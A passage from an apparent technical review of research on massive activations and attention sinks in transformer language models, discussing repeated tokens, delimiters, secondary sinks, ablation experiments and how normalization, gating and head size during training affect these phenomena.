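That last result qualifies an earlier account of LLaMA2-7B. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found that attention heads in the first layer mostly attend to tokens other than the current one, because a token's query and key are nearly orthogonal there. Only the first token attends to itself, because it has no other token to attend to. They concluded that this layer marks the first token, and found one unit in the layer's feed-forward block, number 912, whose gate input perfectly separates first tokens from later ones. The mark may be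 necessary, but Kiya and colleagues' result suggests that it doesn't last if the attention block of layer 2 mixes in other tokens just before the step-up block. Yona and colleagues found this first-layer behaviour only in LLaMA2.

Kiya and colleagues' experiments are also relevant to the disagreement over Mistral. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the first position was a sink in 98.3 percent of heads when it held the start symbol, but in only 3.4 percent when it held an ordinary token. When they swapped the start symbol with the token at position 16, the start symbol was a sink in 63.8 percent of heads at its new position. So Mistral probably gives a high norm to the start symbol but not to an ordinary word in first place, as suggested earlier, although these figures measure attention, not norm, and come from a later version of the model.

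### Repeated tokens

When a token attends only to itself, the attention output contains only that token's own value vector. Kiya and colleagues call this state "Value-non-mixing" and suspect that it, rather than the attention pattern, causes the high norm. A text that consists of one repeated token, without a start symbol, separates the two. Each token can attend to all its predecessors, but the output still contains only the token's own value vector because every value vector is the same.

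In models that add no position vector to the embeddings, the outcome follows from the formula for $y_i$. When a text repeats a single token, all $x_j$ equal the same $x$. The weights in each head sum to one, so every position receives $Mx$, as a first token does. The feed-forward block then maps equal inputs to equal outputs, so the same argument applies at the next layer. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) uses this argument to explain why LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B have no attention sink on these texts, since every repeat has the same massive activations as the first token.

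The argument fails if a model can tell the positions apart inside the hidden state. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each embedding, and its first token remains a sink. Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, found the same contrast, with the sink disappearing in Llama2 and in Bloom, which encodes relative positions in another way. It survived in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, even though that model uses relative positions. GPT-OSS adds a learned term to the denominator of the softmax, so the weights no longer sum to one. If $t$ identical tokens each have score $s$ and the extra term is $e^b$, their weights sum to

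$$\frac{t\,e^{s}}{t\,e^{s}+e^{b}},$$

which grows with $t$. The attention output then has the same direction at every position but a different length, and the hidden states diverge.

Kiya and colleagues next inserted one different token into the repeated sequence. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations appeared at the positions before the inserted token and subsided after it, where the attention output mixes two value vectors. LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2-7B showed the same pattern. In Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Pythia-1B, the effect was weaker and varied more with the choice of tokens. The result supports their explanation in three of the five models, because the repeated tokens did not have to attend only to themselves to become high-norm.

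Yona and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which a start symbol and some text come first and the repetition follows. They proved that as the number of repeats grows without limit, the last repeat's representation approaches that of the same token standing alone. The reason is that attention scores are bounded while the text before the repetition has a fixed length. If it has $k$ tokens and their scores exceed those of the repeated token by at most $B$, their share of the attention after $n$ repeats is at most

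$$\frac{k\,e^{B}}{k\,e^{B}+n}.$$

With $k=5$ and $B=3$, for example, the limit is about 50 percent after 100 repeats and 9 percent after 1,000, which shows why the repetition has to be long. In LLaMA2-7B, the norm of the repeated tokens gradually rose towards that of the start symbol, and a sink appeared after about 1,000 repeats. It took 450 repeats in LLaMA1-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Kiya and colleagues' sequences were only 64 tokens long, so the drop they saw after the inserted token does not rule out a return to high norms much later.

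Repeating a token did not always produce a sink. In LLaMA2-7B, it failed for "Another", "bit" and "dust". Since nearly every token in this model is high-norm when it stands alone, the theorem implies that enough repeats should produce a sink for these three as well. They probably converge too slowly for the lengths tested, but no one has tried longer ones.

The repeated tokens also reach the high-norm direction through the same weights as the start symbol. In LLaMA2-7B, Yona and colleagues traced the high norms of both to units 7890 and 10411 of the step-up feed-forward block, and setting these units to zero sharply reduced both norms. These are the two columns that Mao and colleagues later found through their gating channel. The units for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 198 and 2427, match the columns that Mao and colleagues list for DeepSeek-R1-8B, a model from the same family.

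### Delimiters and the start symbol

Wang and colleagues had noticed that the first full stop in a text becomes high-norm in LLaMA2-7B whatever comes before it, even when it is neither the first token nor a repeat of its neighbours. They suspected that attention played little part. To test this, they removed all attention blocks from the model and passed each of its 32,000 tokens through alone. After layer 2, four of the five tokens with the longest vectors were the full stop, the Chinese full stop, the start symbol and the newline. All four also become high-norm at later positions in the intact model, which earlier work had not identified for the Chinese full stop or the start symbol.

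The embedding and feed-forward blocks are therefore enough to bring these tokens to the trigger direction, whereas first tokens in general depend on the attention block's contribution. In both cases the same step-up block then produces the same output direction. An experiment by Kiya and colleagues supports part of this in intact models. When they moved the start symbol to position 16, it was a sink in 76.0 percent of heads in LLaMA2-7B and 43.1 percent in Llama-3.2-3B.

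Sun and colleagues give a different explanation for delimiters in their 2026 paper. They observe that the embeddings of full stops and newlines are nearly parallel to the learned scale factors of RMSNorm, so their vectors are unusually long after normalization in the early attention blocks. As a result, in many heads a delimiter attends mostly to itself, regardless of the preceding text. The delimiter then resembles a first token, and the same fixed matrices turn it towards the trigger direction. They conclude that a token becomes high-norm because it attends strongly to itself in the early layers.

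The two accounts can both be true of the intact model if self-attention has a smaller role than Sun and colleagues give it. Removing attention sets $y_i$ to zero and complete self-attention sets it to $Mx_i$, so neither brings in content from other tokens. A delimiter could start with most of the projection it needs, and attending to itself could mainly prevent other tokens from disturbing that projection. Wang and colleagues' test rules out the stronger claim that delimiters need the attention matrices to reach the trigger direction, at least in LLaMA2-7B. Kiya and colleagues' finding that self-attention is sufficient for an ordinary token doesn't show that a full stop needs it.

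To test whether the first full stop's attention to itself is protective or unimportant, one could force the token to spread its attention over the preceding words in layers 1 and 2. If its norm still jumped, its attention to itself would be unimportant.

Neither account explains why only the first full stop or line break becomes high-norm in LLaMA2-7B. Without attention, every full stop has the same hidden state, so all of them would become high-norm. Self-attention that ignores the preceding text would also treat them alike. Value-non-mixing doesn't obviously explain the difference either, because in layer 1 a second full stop could divide its attention between itself and the first one and still receive an unmixed value vector. Attention must somehow prevent later delimiters from reaching the trigger direction, so it matters more than Wang and colleagues' test suggests. Kiya and colleagues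 leave open whether their explanation extends to sinks that arise naturally in the middle of a text.

### Secondary sinks

All the tokens discussed so far become high-norm in the same early step-up layers. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found others that become high-norm much later. They located tokens that received unusual amounts of attention in long chains of mathematical reasoning in DeepSeek-14B, a version of Qwen2.5-14B that DeepSeek trained further. Some of these tokens, at positions such as 1120, 2768 and 9530, behaved like ordinary tokens through almost half of the network. At layer 23 (22 in the paper, which counts from zero), their norms jumped and their vectors turned towards that of the start symbol.

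Wong and colleagues then used this direction to find more cases. They counted a token as a sink if its hidden state had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the first token's at the same layer, and called it secondary if it emerged later than the first token's sink. The threshold allows angles of up to 18 degrees, much wider than the averages for high-norm tokens in the table of eight models. The search would miss any high-norm token whose hidden state points elsewhere, so its results can't show that all late high-norm tokens share the direction.

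For 75 secondary sinks in DeepSeek-14B, the inputs to the layer-23 feed-forward block had low cosine similarity to the start symbol's vector, but the block's outputs were almost parallel to it. The researchers also collected the inputs of 250 sink tokens and computed their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary most. A few components captured most of the variation. When the researchers fed the leading components to the block one at a time, in both signs and at several strengths, the block turned them towards the same sink direction. It amplified components whose output was aligned with that direction and suppressed the others.

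Wong and colleagues read this as several perpendicular inputs leading to one output. A single trigger direction can also explain it. In the quadratic account, two perpendicular inputs at 45 degrees to that direction each produce half the maximum output, along the same line.

The result strengthens the claim that the high-norm direction does not depend on position, because it covers tokens thousands of positions into a text and vectors produced by a separate set of weights. In LLaMA2-7B, initial and repeated tokens may share a direction only because they pass through the same step-up block. In DeepSeek-14B, the first token's vector comes from layer 5 and the secondary sinks' vectors come from layer 23, so training gave two separate feed-forward blocks nearly the same output direction.

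To see how common such tokens are, Wong and colleagues gave models from 11 families 30 reasoning texts that DeepSeek-14B had written for problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. Layers are numbered from one below.

| Model | Layers that create most secondary sinks | Number of secondary sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17 (100%) | 105 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17 (100%) | 134 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 23 (100%) | 75 |
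| Qwen2.5-32B | 39 (99%) | 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10 (74%), 9 (14%), 39 (9%) | 7,662 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10 (38%), 9 (37%), 8 (23%) | 33,727 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18 (43%) | 7 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 13 (33%), 14 (22%), 15 (15%) | 68,709 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 0 |

Secondary sinks occurred mostly in Qwen models and in DeepSeek models built on them. CodeLlama, Mathstral and the smallest Qwen3 models had none. Qwen2-7B had 7 secondary sinks and its mathematical version had 68,709, which led Wong and colleagues to suggest that secondary sinks support reasoning. But all the texts were mathematical, so the difference may only reflect how familiar each model was with such material.

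For Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, the table lists the same layers in which Ngnawé and colleagues found that feed-forward blocks enlarge certain image tokens. The main layers differ in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. In Qwen3-32B, nearly all secondary sinks arise within three layers of the first token's jump at layer 7, so the distinction between primary and secondary sinks is weak in that model.

Unlike first tokens, secondary sinks seem to approach the trigger direction gradually. They are mostly line breaks, digits and punctuation, and in the early layers of DeepSeek-14B they look like other tokens of that kind. By layer 20 the two groups form distinct clusters. Replacing a future sink's activations with the average of ordinary tokens often prevented the sink, and worked better at later layers. Attention and feed-forward blocks both help separate the two groups, so neither the token's identity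 nor its attending only to itself is an obvious explanation.

Secondary sinks also attract less attention than primary ones, and they last for only 2 to 22 layers, while a primary sink persists through most of the network. Secondary sinks whose feed-forward output has a larger norm at the layer where they arise receive more attention and last longer. The longer duration is unsurprising, since later layers change the direction of a longer vector less. If the cosine threshold of 0.95 also determines when a sink ends, a token stops being a sink once the part of its vector perpendicular to the first token's direction is about a third as long as the part along that direction. This happens sooner when the part along that direction is small.

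## Experiments that alter the direction in trained models

RMSNorm removes the length of a high-norm token before every attention block but leaves its direction largely intact. Attention heads in later layers therefore receive nearly the same input from every such token, and many heads send much of their attention to these tokens. If the model relies on this, removing the large vector should harm the tokens that attend to the high-norm token as well as the high-norm token itself.

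### From a constant direction to an attention sink

In the LLaMA2-7B example from 2024, one token's massive activations appeared to be about three times as large as another's, with the same ratio between the two massive channels in both tokens. If RMSNorm rescales both vectors to length 64, this threefold difference disappears. Ignoring the learned scale factors, each vector then has values of about 55 and 33 in the massive channels and close to zero in the others. Sun and colleagues observed the same effect in Microsoft's Phi-2, which uses LayerNorm, an older normalization that also subtracts the vector's mean.

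Each attention head multiplies the normalized vector $x$ by its key matrix. If only the massive channels $C$ matter, the key is

$$k\approx\sum_{i\in C}x_i\,w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the column of the key matrix that belongs to channel $i$. The values $x_i$ are nearly the same for all high-norm tokens, so within a given head $k$ is nearly constant, whatever the text. In their 2026 paper, Sun and colleagues found that these keys typically occupy only one or two dimensions of a head's key space, which has 128 dimensions in LLaMA2-7B. The score that a later token gives a high-norm token, $q\cdot k/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, then depends almost entirely on the later token's query $q$.

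In LLaMA2-7B, many scores between ordinary tokens are negative, while the scores for high-norm tokens are slightly positive. The softmax turns this gap into a large difference in attention. If one token's score exceeds the scores of $n-1$ others by $g$, its share of the attention is

$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-g}}.$$

A gap of 6 gives the token 80 percent of the attention among 100 tokens but only 9 percent among 4,096. The token would need a gap of about 10.5 to receive 90 percent in the longer text.

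Not every head becomes a sink head. Sun and colleagues used t-SNE to map the queries and keys of one sink head and one other head in two dimensions. In the sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens lay closer to the high-norm keys than to the ordinary keys, while in the other head they were about equally far from both. t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods rather than inner products, so these maps illustrate the explanation without testing it. The derivation also leaves out the rotation of queries and keys by position, although Kiya and colleagues' experiments suggest that the rotation matters little for the first token.

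High-norm tokens also have nearly constant value vectors. In 2024, Sun and colleagues split the attention output in LLaMA2-7B into the part from high-norm tokens and the part from all others. The first part was nearly identical at every later position, and within a layer it was very similar across different inputs. A sink head therefore adds roughly the same vector to each token, like the constant term in a linear equation. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) explains why this could be useful. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant, and a token that has little effect on the output is a safe choice.

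### Replacing massive activations with zero or with their mean

To find out whether a model needs its massive activations, Sun and colleagues set them to zero in the hidden state where they first appear, after layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. In a second version, they replaced the activations with their average over 100 sequences. If a model needs the large values but not any information they carry about the text, setting them to zero should damage the model and replacing them with their average should not.

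The table shows perplexity on WikiText and average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error, so a model that guessed evenly among LLaMA2's 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
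| | set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| | set to mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Random guessing would score about 40 percent on these benchmarks, so setting at most four numbers to zero destroyed the models' ability to answer. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no measurable harm.

The edit changes only one or two tokens, but perplexity averages over a whole text. Most of the increase in perplexity must therefore come from other tokens, which the edit can affect only through attention. This supports the attention-sink explanation, but it doesn't show which part of the sink matters. Without its massive activations, a first token loses both its constant key and its constant value vector. Predictions at other tokens may then get worse because their attention moves elsewhere, or because they no longer receive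 the constant value vector. Restoring only the original keys, or only the original values, would separate the two effects.

The result for the mean is less surprising given how little the massive activations vary. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest average 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, with standard deviations of 141.0 and 83.0. Each standard deviation is 5.5 percent of the average's magnitude, as it would be if the vector changed in length but not direction. RMSNorm would remove most of that variation. The test therefore shows that the model doesn't depend on the exact size of the massive activations. The token could still supply information the model needs through its thousands of other channels, which the experiment left unchanged.

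Sun and colleagues made a more complete replacement in image models with registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the massive activations occur in one of these tokens. Replacing every register's entire vector with its average at every layer left ImageNet accuracy at 87.0 percent. In three smaller models, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. However, registers don't have to represent a word or patch, so the same replacement might do more harm when applied to a full stop in a language model.

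### Preventing the jump

Wang and colleagues intervened one step earlier, removing the component along the trigger direction just before the feed-forward block of layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B. The high norms disappeared, the final outputs had an abnormal scale, and the model produced random text.

For an average initial token, removing that component only shortens the vector by about 10 percent and turns it by about 25 degrees, yet it prevents an output of length 930. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the component causes the jump. It is weaker evidence than the zeroing test of how much the model needs the large vector, because Wang and colleagues illustrate the result with an example and give no perplexity. Removing an equally large component in another direction would show how much of the damage comes from losing the jump and how much from disturbing an early layer.

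Oh and colleagues instead changed the weights that produce the jump. They gave each model its start symbol, found the five units with the largest values in the intermediate vector of the step-up block, and set the gate and up rows of these units to zero. In Llama-3-8B, this changes 40,960 weights, about 0.0005 percent of the model. In the opposite test, they kept only these five units and set the rows of all others in the block to zero. The table shows average perplexity over three text collections, with average benchmark accuracy in brackets.

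| Model | Unchanged | Five units removed | Only five units kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.22 (73.0%) | 122.74 (39.4%) | 20.95 (71.0%) |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.43 (80.1%) | 7,707 (38.9%) | 6.89 (59.4%) |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.61 (81.3%) | 1,135 (38.1%) | 5.81 (76.4%) |

Removing five units did far more damage than removing all the others. Oh and colleagues conclude that pre-training concentrates on these weights. The data also fit a narrower reading, in which the model can largely do without this early block's processing of ordinary tokens because the residual stream carries them past the block. A high-norm token depends on the block because its large vector comes from there. In Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of up to 13 billion parameters, keeping a single unit nearly restored the original accuracy, whereas models of 70 billion or more needed about 30.

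Other model families responded differently. Removing five units severely disrupted Mistral-7B. Mixtral has eight alternative feed-forward blocks in each layer and uses two of them per token. Its performance declined considerably but did not collapse when the researchers removed 50 units from the block that handles the start symbol. In the Phi-3 family, the effect depended on model size. Oh and colleagues suggest that dropout, the random omission of block outputs during training, made Phi-3-medium less dependent on these weights. But the norm in this model also rises in more than one layer, so changing a single layer may have left part of the increase in place.

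These results are consistent with the gating-channel sweep in LLaMA-3.2-1B, where preventing the jump weakened the sink. They also show that the rest of the model can depend heavily on one early block.

### Clamping the massive channels

Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, measured attention and prediction error in the same experiment on eight sequences. In every layer, Li fixed the three largest massive channels at zero or at their median for that layer, and used three random channels as a control.

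| Model | Attention to start symbol, before and after | Loss, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.547, 0.550 | 3.8, 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640, 0.713 | 3.4, 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675, 0.049 | 3.2, 14.1 |

In Llama-3-8B, the attention sink disappeared and the loss rose above 11.8, the value for guessing evenly among the model's 128,256 tokens. This is expected if the constant direction produces a constant key. Clamping random channels raised the loss by at most 0.18.

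In GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, the same change left the sink in place but still severely damaged the models, so they need the massive channels for something other than the sink. Li attributes the difference to normalization, because GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm while Llama uses RMSNorm. The models also differ in size, feed-forward design and positional encoding, any of which could matter. GPT-2's learned position vectors also distinguish the first token. Its high-norm vector may also have enough length outside the three clamped channels to keep its key recognizable.

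Li describes the effect on Llama-3-8B as surgical because average attention barely changed for the current token (from 0.047 to 0.044) and the previous one (from 0.046 to 0.040). The numbers also fit a much less selective effect. If every token in a sequence of 128 spread its attention evenly over all the tokens it can see, the average weights would be 0.042 for the start symbol, 0.042 for the current token and 0.035 for the previous one. The entropy, which measures how evenly attention is spread, would be 3.88 nats. Clamping raised the measured entropy from 1.37 to 3.84. If Li's averages cover all positions, attention had become almost completely even, and individual heads may have lost their patterns even though the averages barely changed. Checking whether heads that had mostly attended to the previous token still did so would show whether clamping removed only the sink.

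The damage is also harder to interpret than in the 2024 zeroing test, because clamping a channel changes it at every token in every layer. The loss may rise partly because ordinary tokens need these channels too. Clamping random channels is an imperfect control for this, since ordinary tokens may use the massive channels more than they use an average channel. Clamping the massive channels only at the high-norm tokens in one run, and only at all other tokens in another, would separate the two causes.

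### A direction that barely affects the vocabulary

The interventions described so far show that models depend on the large vector, but not what keeps it from overwhelming their predictions, as a vector twenty times as long as its neighbours easily could. Cancedda examined where the vector lies relative to the unembedding matrix, which turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

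The singular vectors of this matrix divide the space of hidden states into directions with strong and weak effects on the scores. Cancedda calls the 5 percent of directions with the weakest effects the dark subspace. In LLaMA2-13B, it has 256 of the 5,120 dimensions. The large vector that layer 4 adds to the start symbol lies almost entirely in this subspace, whereas a random vector would have about 5 percent of its squared length there. The corresponding vectors in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-70B also lie almost entirely in the dark subspace, although the 70B model builds its vector in two steps, at layers 3 and 9.

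Cancedda then removed parts of the hidden states and measured the loss on 405 English texts with 13,268 tokens. When the filter removed the weak directions, the loss after layer 4 stayed high unless the filter kept the weakest 5 percent. In two further tests, Cancedda traced this effect to the first token.

In one test, Cancedda swapped the filtered components between tokens at the same position in different texts. The start symbol has the same vector in every text, so the swap changed every token except the first. Because the first token was undamaged, keeping the last 5 percent no longer produced a sharp improvement. The improvement returned when Cancedda filtered only the first token. The swap is similar to replacing massive activations with their mean, because it gives each ordinary token a realistic dark component from the wrong text. It shows that the model works without the text-specific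 part of that component, though it may still depend on a component of typical size.

Removing other directions raised the loss moderately when the dark subspace was preserved. Removing a quarter of all directions after layer 13, but not the darkest 5 percent, raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74 and the perplexity from 11.8 to 15.5, so the removed directions had some use. In sample outputs, the model still wrote coherent sentences with 10 percent of the directions removed after layer 4, provided the filter kept the dark subspace. When a filter removed dark directions instead, the output broke down into strings such as repeated letters and numbers. Cancedda suggests that heads without a sink copy too much from earlier tokens, which would explain the repetition.

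The vector's location in a dark subspace helps explain why a model can carry it, since whatever remains of it at the end has little direct influence on the scores of individual words. But it can still affect them indirectly, because RMSNorm also precedes the unembedding matrix. If the large vector reached that point, normalization would weaken the token's content about twentyfold, as it does in the middle layers, and the model would predict almost the same probability for many words. To predict the second token of a text from the first, the model must therefore cancel the vector before the output. In LLaMA2-13B, the last few layers erase the vector and replace it with one that encodes this prediction.

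The vector's location also does not explain why it does no harm to the tokens that attend to it. Each head's output matrix transforms the first token's value vector before those tokens receive it. The result need not lie in the dark subspace, and its effect depends on the head's weights.

Cancedda also looked for tokens other than the first that receive steady attention from many later tokens. In LLaMA2-13B, these accounted for 12,236 of 404,748 token-layer combinations. From about the middle third of the network onward, they had unusually large components in the dark subspace, but their cosine similarity to the start symbol was close to zero. A token can therefore have a large component in the dark subspace and attract attention without pointing along the high-norm direction.

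### Weakening the direction

Shi and colleagues start from the opposite concern. They argue that a constant direction gives attention a stable reference point but makes it less able to adapt to different inputs. Their method, WeMask, begins at the step-up layer and masks channels of the attention input that have large RMSNorm scale factors. The aim is to loosen the direction without destroying the token's representation. They applied it to a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B without further training, at a mask rate of 0.1:

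| Benchmark | Without WeMask | With WeMask | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.77 ± 0.14 | 54.32 ± 0.17 | 0.55 |
| PIQA | 80.30 ± 0.00 | 80.69 ± 0.00 | 0.39 |
| ARC-Challenge | 86.69 ± 0.00 | 87.54 ± 0.00 | 0.85 |
| MathQA | 37.25 ± 0.00 | 37.76 ± 0.00 | 0.51 |
| StrategyQA | 64.15 ± 0.00 | 64.24 ± 0.00 | 0.09 |

Scores rose on every benchmark, but by less than half a percentage point on average. On MMLU, the gain is about two and a half times the combined reported error. The reported errors of zero in the other rows probably mean that repeated runs gave identical answers. They don't measure how much the result depends on the particular questions in the test. The standard ARC-Challenge test has 1,172 questions, so a gain of 0.85 points is ten more correct answers. If masking had corrected 30 answers and spoiled 20, the standard error of that difference would be about seven answers. The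 improvement across all the benchmarks is evidence for the method, but the individual gains are too small to be strong evidence on their own.

WeMask also weakened the attention sinks without eliminating them. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that sinks are useful but stronger than they should be. That explanation requires the masked channels to be the ones that make the direction rigid, which is uncertain. Shin and colleagues found that the scale factors can greatly change the direction of sink tokens, so the largest factors need not belong to the massive channels. If they belong to other channels, masking would remove ordinary content and could make the input from a high-norm token even more constant. The explanation also requires that masking an equal number of other channels produce a smaller gain or none.

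### Dependence and necessity

Severe damage after an edit shows that the trained model relies on what the edit removed. It doesn't show that every capable model needs it, because the remaining weights were trained with the large vector present. Attention heads learned queries that match the vector's key, and later layers adapted to the resulting output. Removing the vector leaves these weights unchanged but takes away an input they adapted to.

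Google's Gemma-2 models are a counterexample to the stronger claim that a useful language model needs a large shared vector. They normalize the output of each block as well as its input, and their hidden states look very different from those of Llama. Oh and colleagues found no attention sinks in them. Setting the gate and up matrices of the selected layer entirely to zero caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. Gemma-2 seems not to have a shared vector comparable to Llama's, so this result doesn't show that it tolerates the loss of one better than Llama does. The models that Sun and colleagues trained with a changed normalization also work without such a vector.

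A Llama model can also become much less dependent on its critical units after pre-training. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for 579 steps while randomly setting the weights of the five critical units to zero, with a probability that fell from 80 percent at the start to zero by the end. They kept the original weights frozen and trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. They then removed the three most important units from the fine-tuned models. The figures are average accuracies after this removal for two kinds of adapter, LoRA and DoRA.

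| Model and adapter | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with random removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LoRA | 40.4% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, DoRA | 40.3% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7B, LoRA | 55.9% | 67.2% |
| Mistral-7B, DoRA | 56.4% | 73.3% |

Before the removal, the two DoRA versions of Llama-3-8B had accuracies of 76.1 and 76.4 percent. Brief fine-tuning with DoRA was therefore enough to prevent most of the collapse in this model, but fine-tuning with LoRA was not. The DoRA model may have learned to work without the large vector, or its adapter may have learned to produce the vector through other units. Measuring the first token's norm and direction after the removal would distinguish these two explanations.

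## Experiments and observations during training

Editing a trained model does not explain why training produced the large vector, so researchers have also examined checkpoints, which are saved intermediate states of a training run, and trained models from scratch with one design choice changed.

### When the direction forms

Wang and colleagues examined published training checkpoints of the Pythia models. In models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the initial token and the full stop already had much higher norms than other tokens after 5,000 of 143,000 training steps. In vision transformers, by contrast, high-norm patches appear only late in training and only in large models.

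The direction takes longer to settle than the norm takes to rise. Wang and colleagues compared the high-norm directions of Pythia-1B checkpoints 10,000 steps apart and found that the angle between consecutive directions shrank as training went on. They plotted the angles but did not give numerical values. Fine-tuning hardly changes the direction.

One would expect the angle between successive checkpoints to shrink for almost any direction in a model, because the learning rate normally falls during training and all weights then change less. Small angles can also add up. Thirteen turns of 5 degrees each would move the direction by about 18 degrees if they were unrelated and by 65 degrees if they all went the same way. The angle between each checkpoint and the final model would better show when the direction formed.

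### Feed-forward and normalization design

Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest set of training experiments. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model similar to Llama on web text, then retrained it many times, changing one setting each time. They give the budget as 100 billion tokens, but their appendix lists 5,000 steps of two million tokens each, which would total only 10 billion. For each model, they report perplexity, the largest single activation, and a sink ratio, which is the share of attention heads in which some early position of a 64-token text receives, on average, more than 0.3 of the attention.

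| Change to the model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Peak activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (gated feed-forward block, pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Ungated feed-forward block with GeLU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Single linear layer as feed-forward block | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention blocks only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalization, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
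| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The first four rows limit how much the quadratic account of the step-up block can explain. A GeLU block does not multiply two functions of its input, so its output grows roughly in proportion to a strong input. The GeLU model's peak is still almost as high as the baseline's. Models with linear blocks or no feed-forward blocks also reach peaks above 600, but over several layers, much as in DINOv2. The gated block therefore helps explain why the vector appears so suddenly in Llama models, but training can produce large activations without it.

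Normalization has a greater effect. Models with sandwich normalization or DynamicTanh predict text as well as the baseline and have similar or higher sink ratios, but their peaks are 7 to 40 times lower. The conference version of the paper, *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, identifies pre-norm as the key choice that lets massive activations and sinks occur together.

### Why pre-norm lets a large vector accumulate

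A pre-norm model puts no limit on what a block can add to the residual stream, and it rescales the stream before the next block reads it. A very long vector therefore costs the model little in prediction error, provided that a late block cancels it. Sandwich normalization also rescales each block's output:

$$h_{i+1}=h_i+\mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))\big).$$

With 4,096 channels and no learned scale factors, each update then has a length of 64. One block can therefore raise a single activation by at most 64, so a peak of 520 takes at least nine blocks, and the baseline's peak of 3,818 would take at least 60 of the model's 64 blocks. Scale factors above 1 raise this limit, but the model would have to learn large ones to reproduce a jump in one block.

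DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that squashes each channel separately. A huge activation then saturates only its own channel and no longer shrinks the token's other channels, which removes one possible benefit of huge activations.

The query-key variant removes the normalization at the attention block's input and normalizes only queries and keys. Sun and colleagues take its low peak of 92 as confirmation that massive activations exist mainly to influence queries and keys. But the effect on value vectors would explain the low peak equally well. Without normalization at the input, a token's value vector grows with its hidden state, so a very long hidden state would dominate the attention output of every token that attends to it.

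All these runs measured size, not angle, so they give only indirect evidence about the shared direction. A smaller constant vector should make first tokens less parallel. In the earlier LLaMA2-7B illustration, the constant was 932 and the content 47, which put two tokens 4 degrees apart. If the constant shrank by the same factor as the peak did under sandwich normalization and the content stayed the same, the angle would grow to about 28 degrees, and the tokens would still have a clear common direction. Sun and colleagues report that the DynamicTanh model also uses the first token as a stable reference point, so its first tokens may well share a direction despite their modest activations.

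### Gates, head size, context length and weight decay

The remaining experiments change the attention block or the training procedure:

| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Peak activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (32 heads of dimension 128) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Gate per channel, computed from the hidden state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate per head, computed from the hidden state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
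| One gate per token, computed from the hidden state | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Gate per head, same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| 32 heads of dimension 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| 512 heads of dimension 8 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Context of 256 tokens | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
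| Loss only at positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

The gates scale the output of attention. When each head or channel has its own gate that depends on the current hidden state, sinks and massive activations nearly disappear and perplexity stays the same. A fixed gate leaves most sinks in place and only halves the peak activation.

Heads of dimension 8 have few sinks, which Sun and colleagues attribute to having too few dimensions to separate the sink's key from ordinary keys. Shrinking 32 heads from dimension 128 to 8 also makes the attention block 16 times smaller in total. Using 512 heads of dimension 8 restores the total size. The sink ratio then stays low, but the peak activation recovers to 1,205, so part of the drop in peak activation comes from the smaller attention block rather than the smaller heads.

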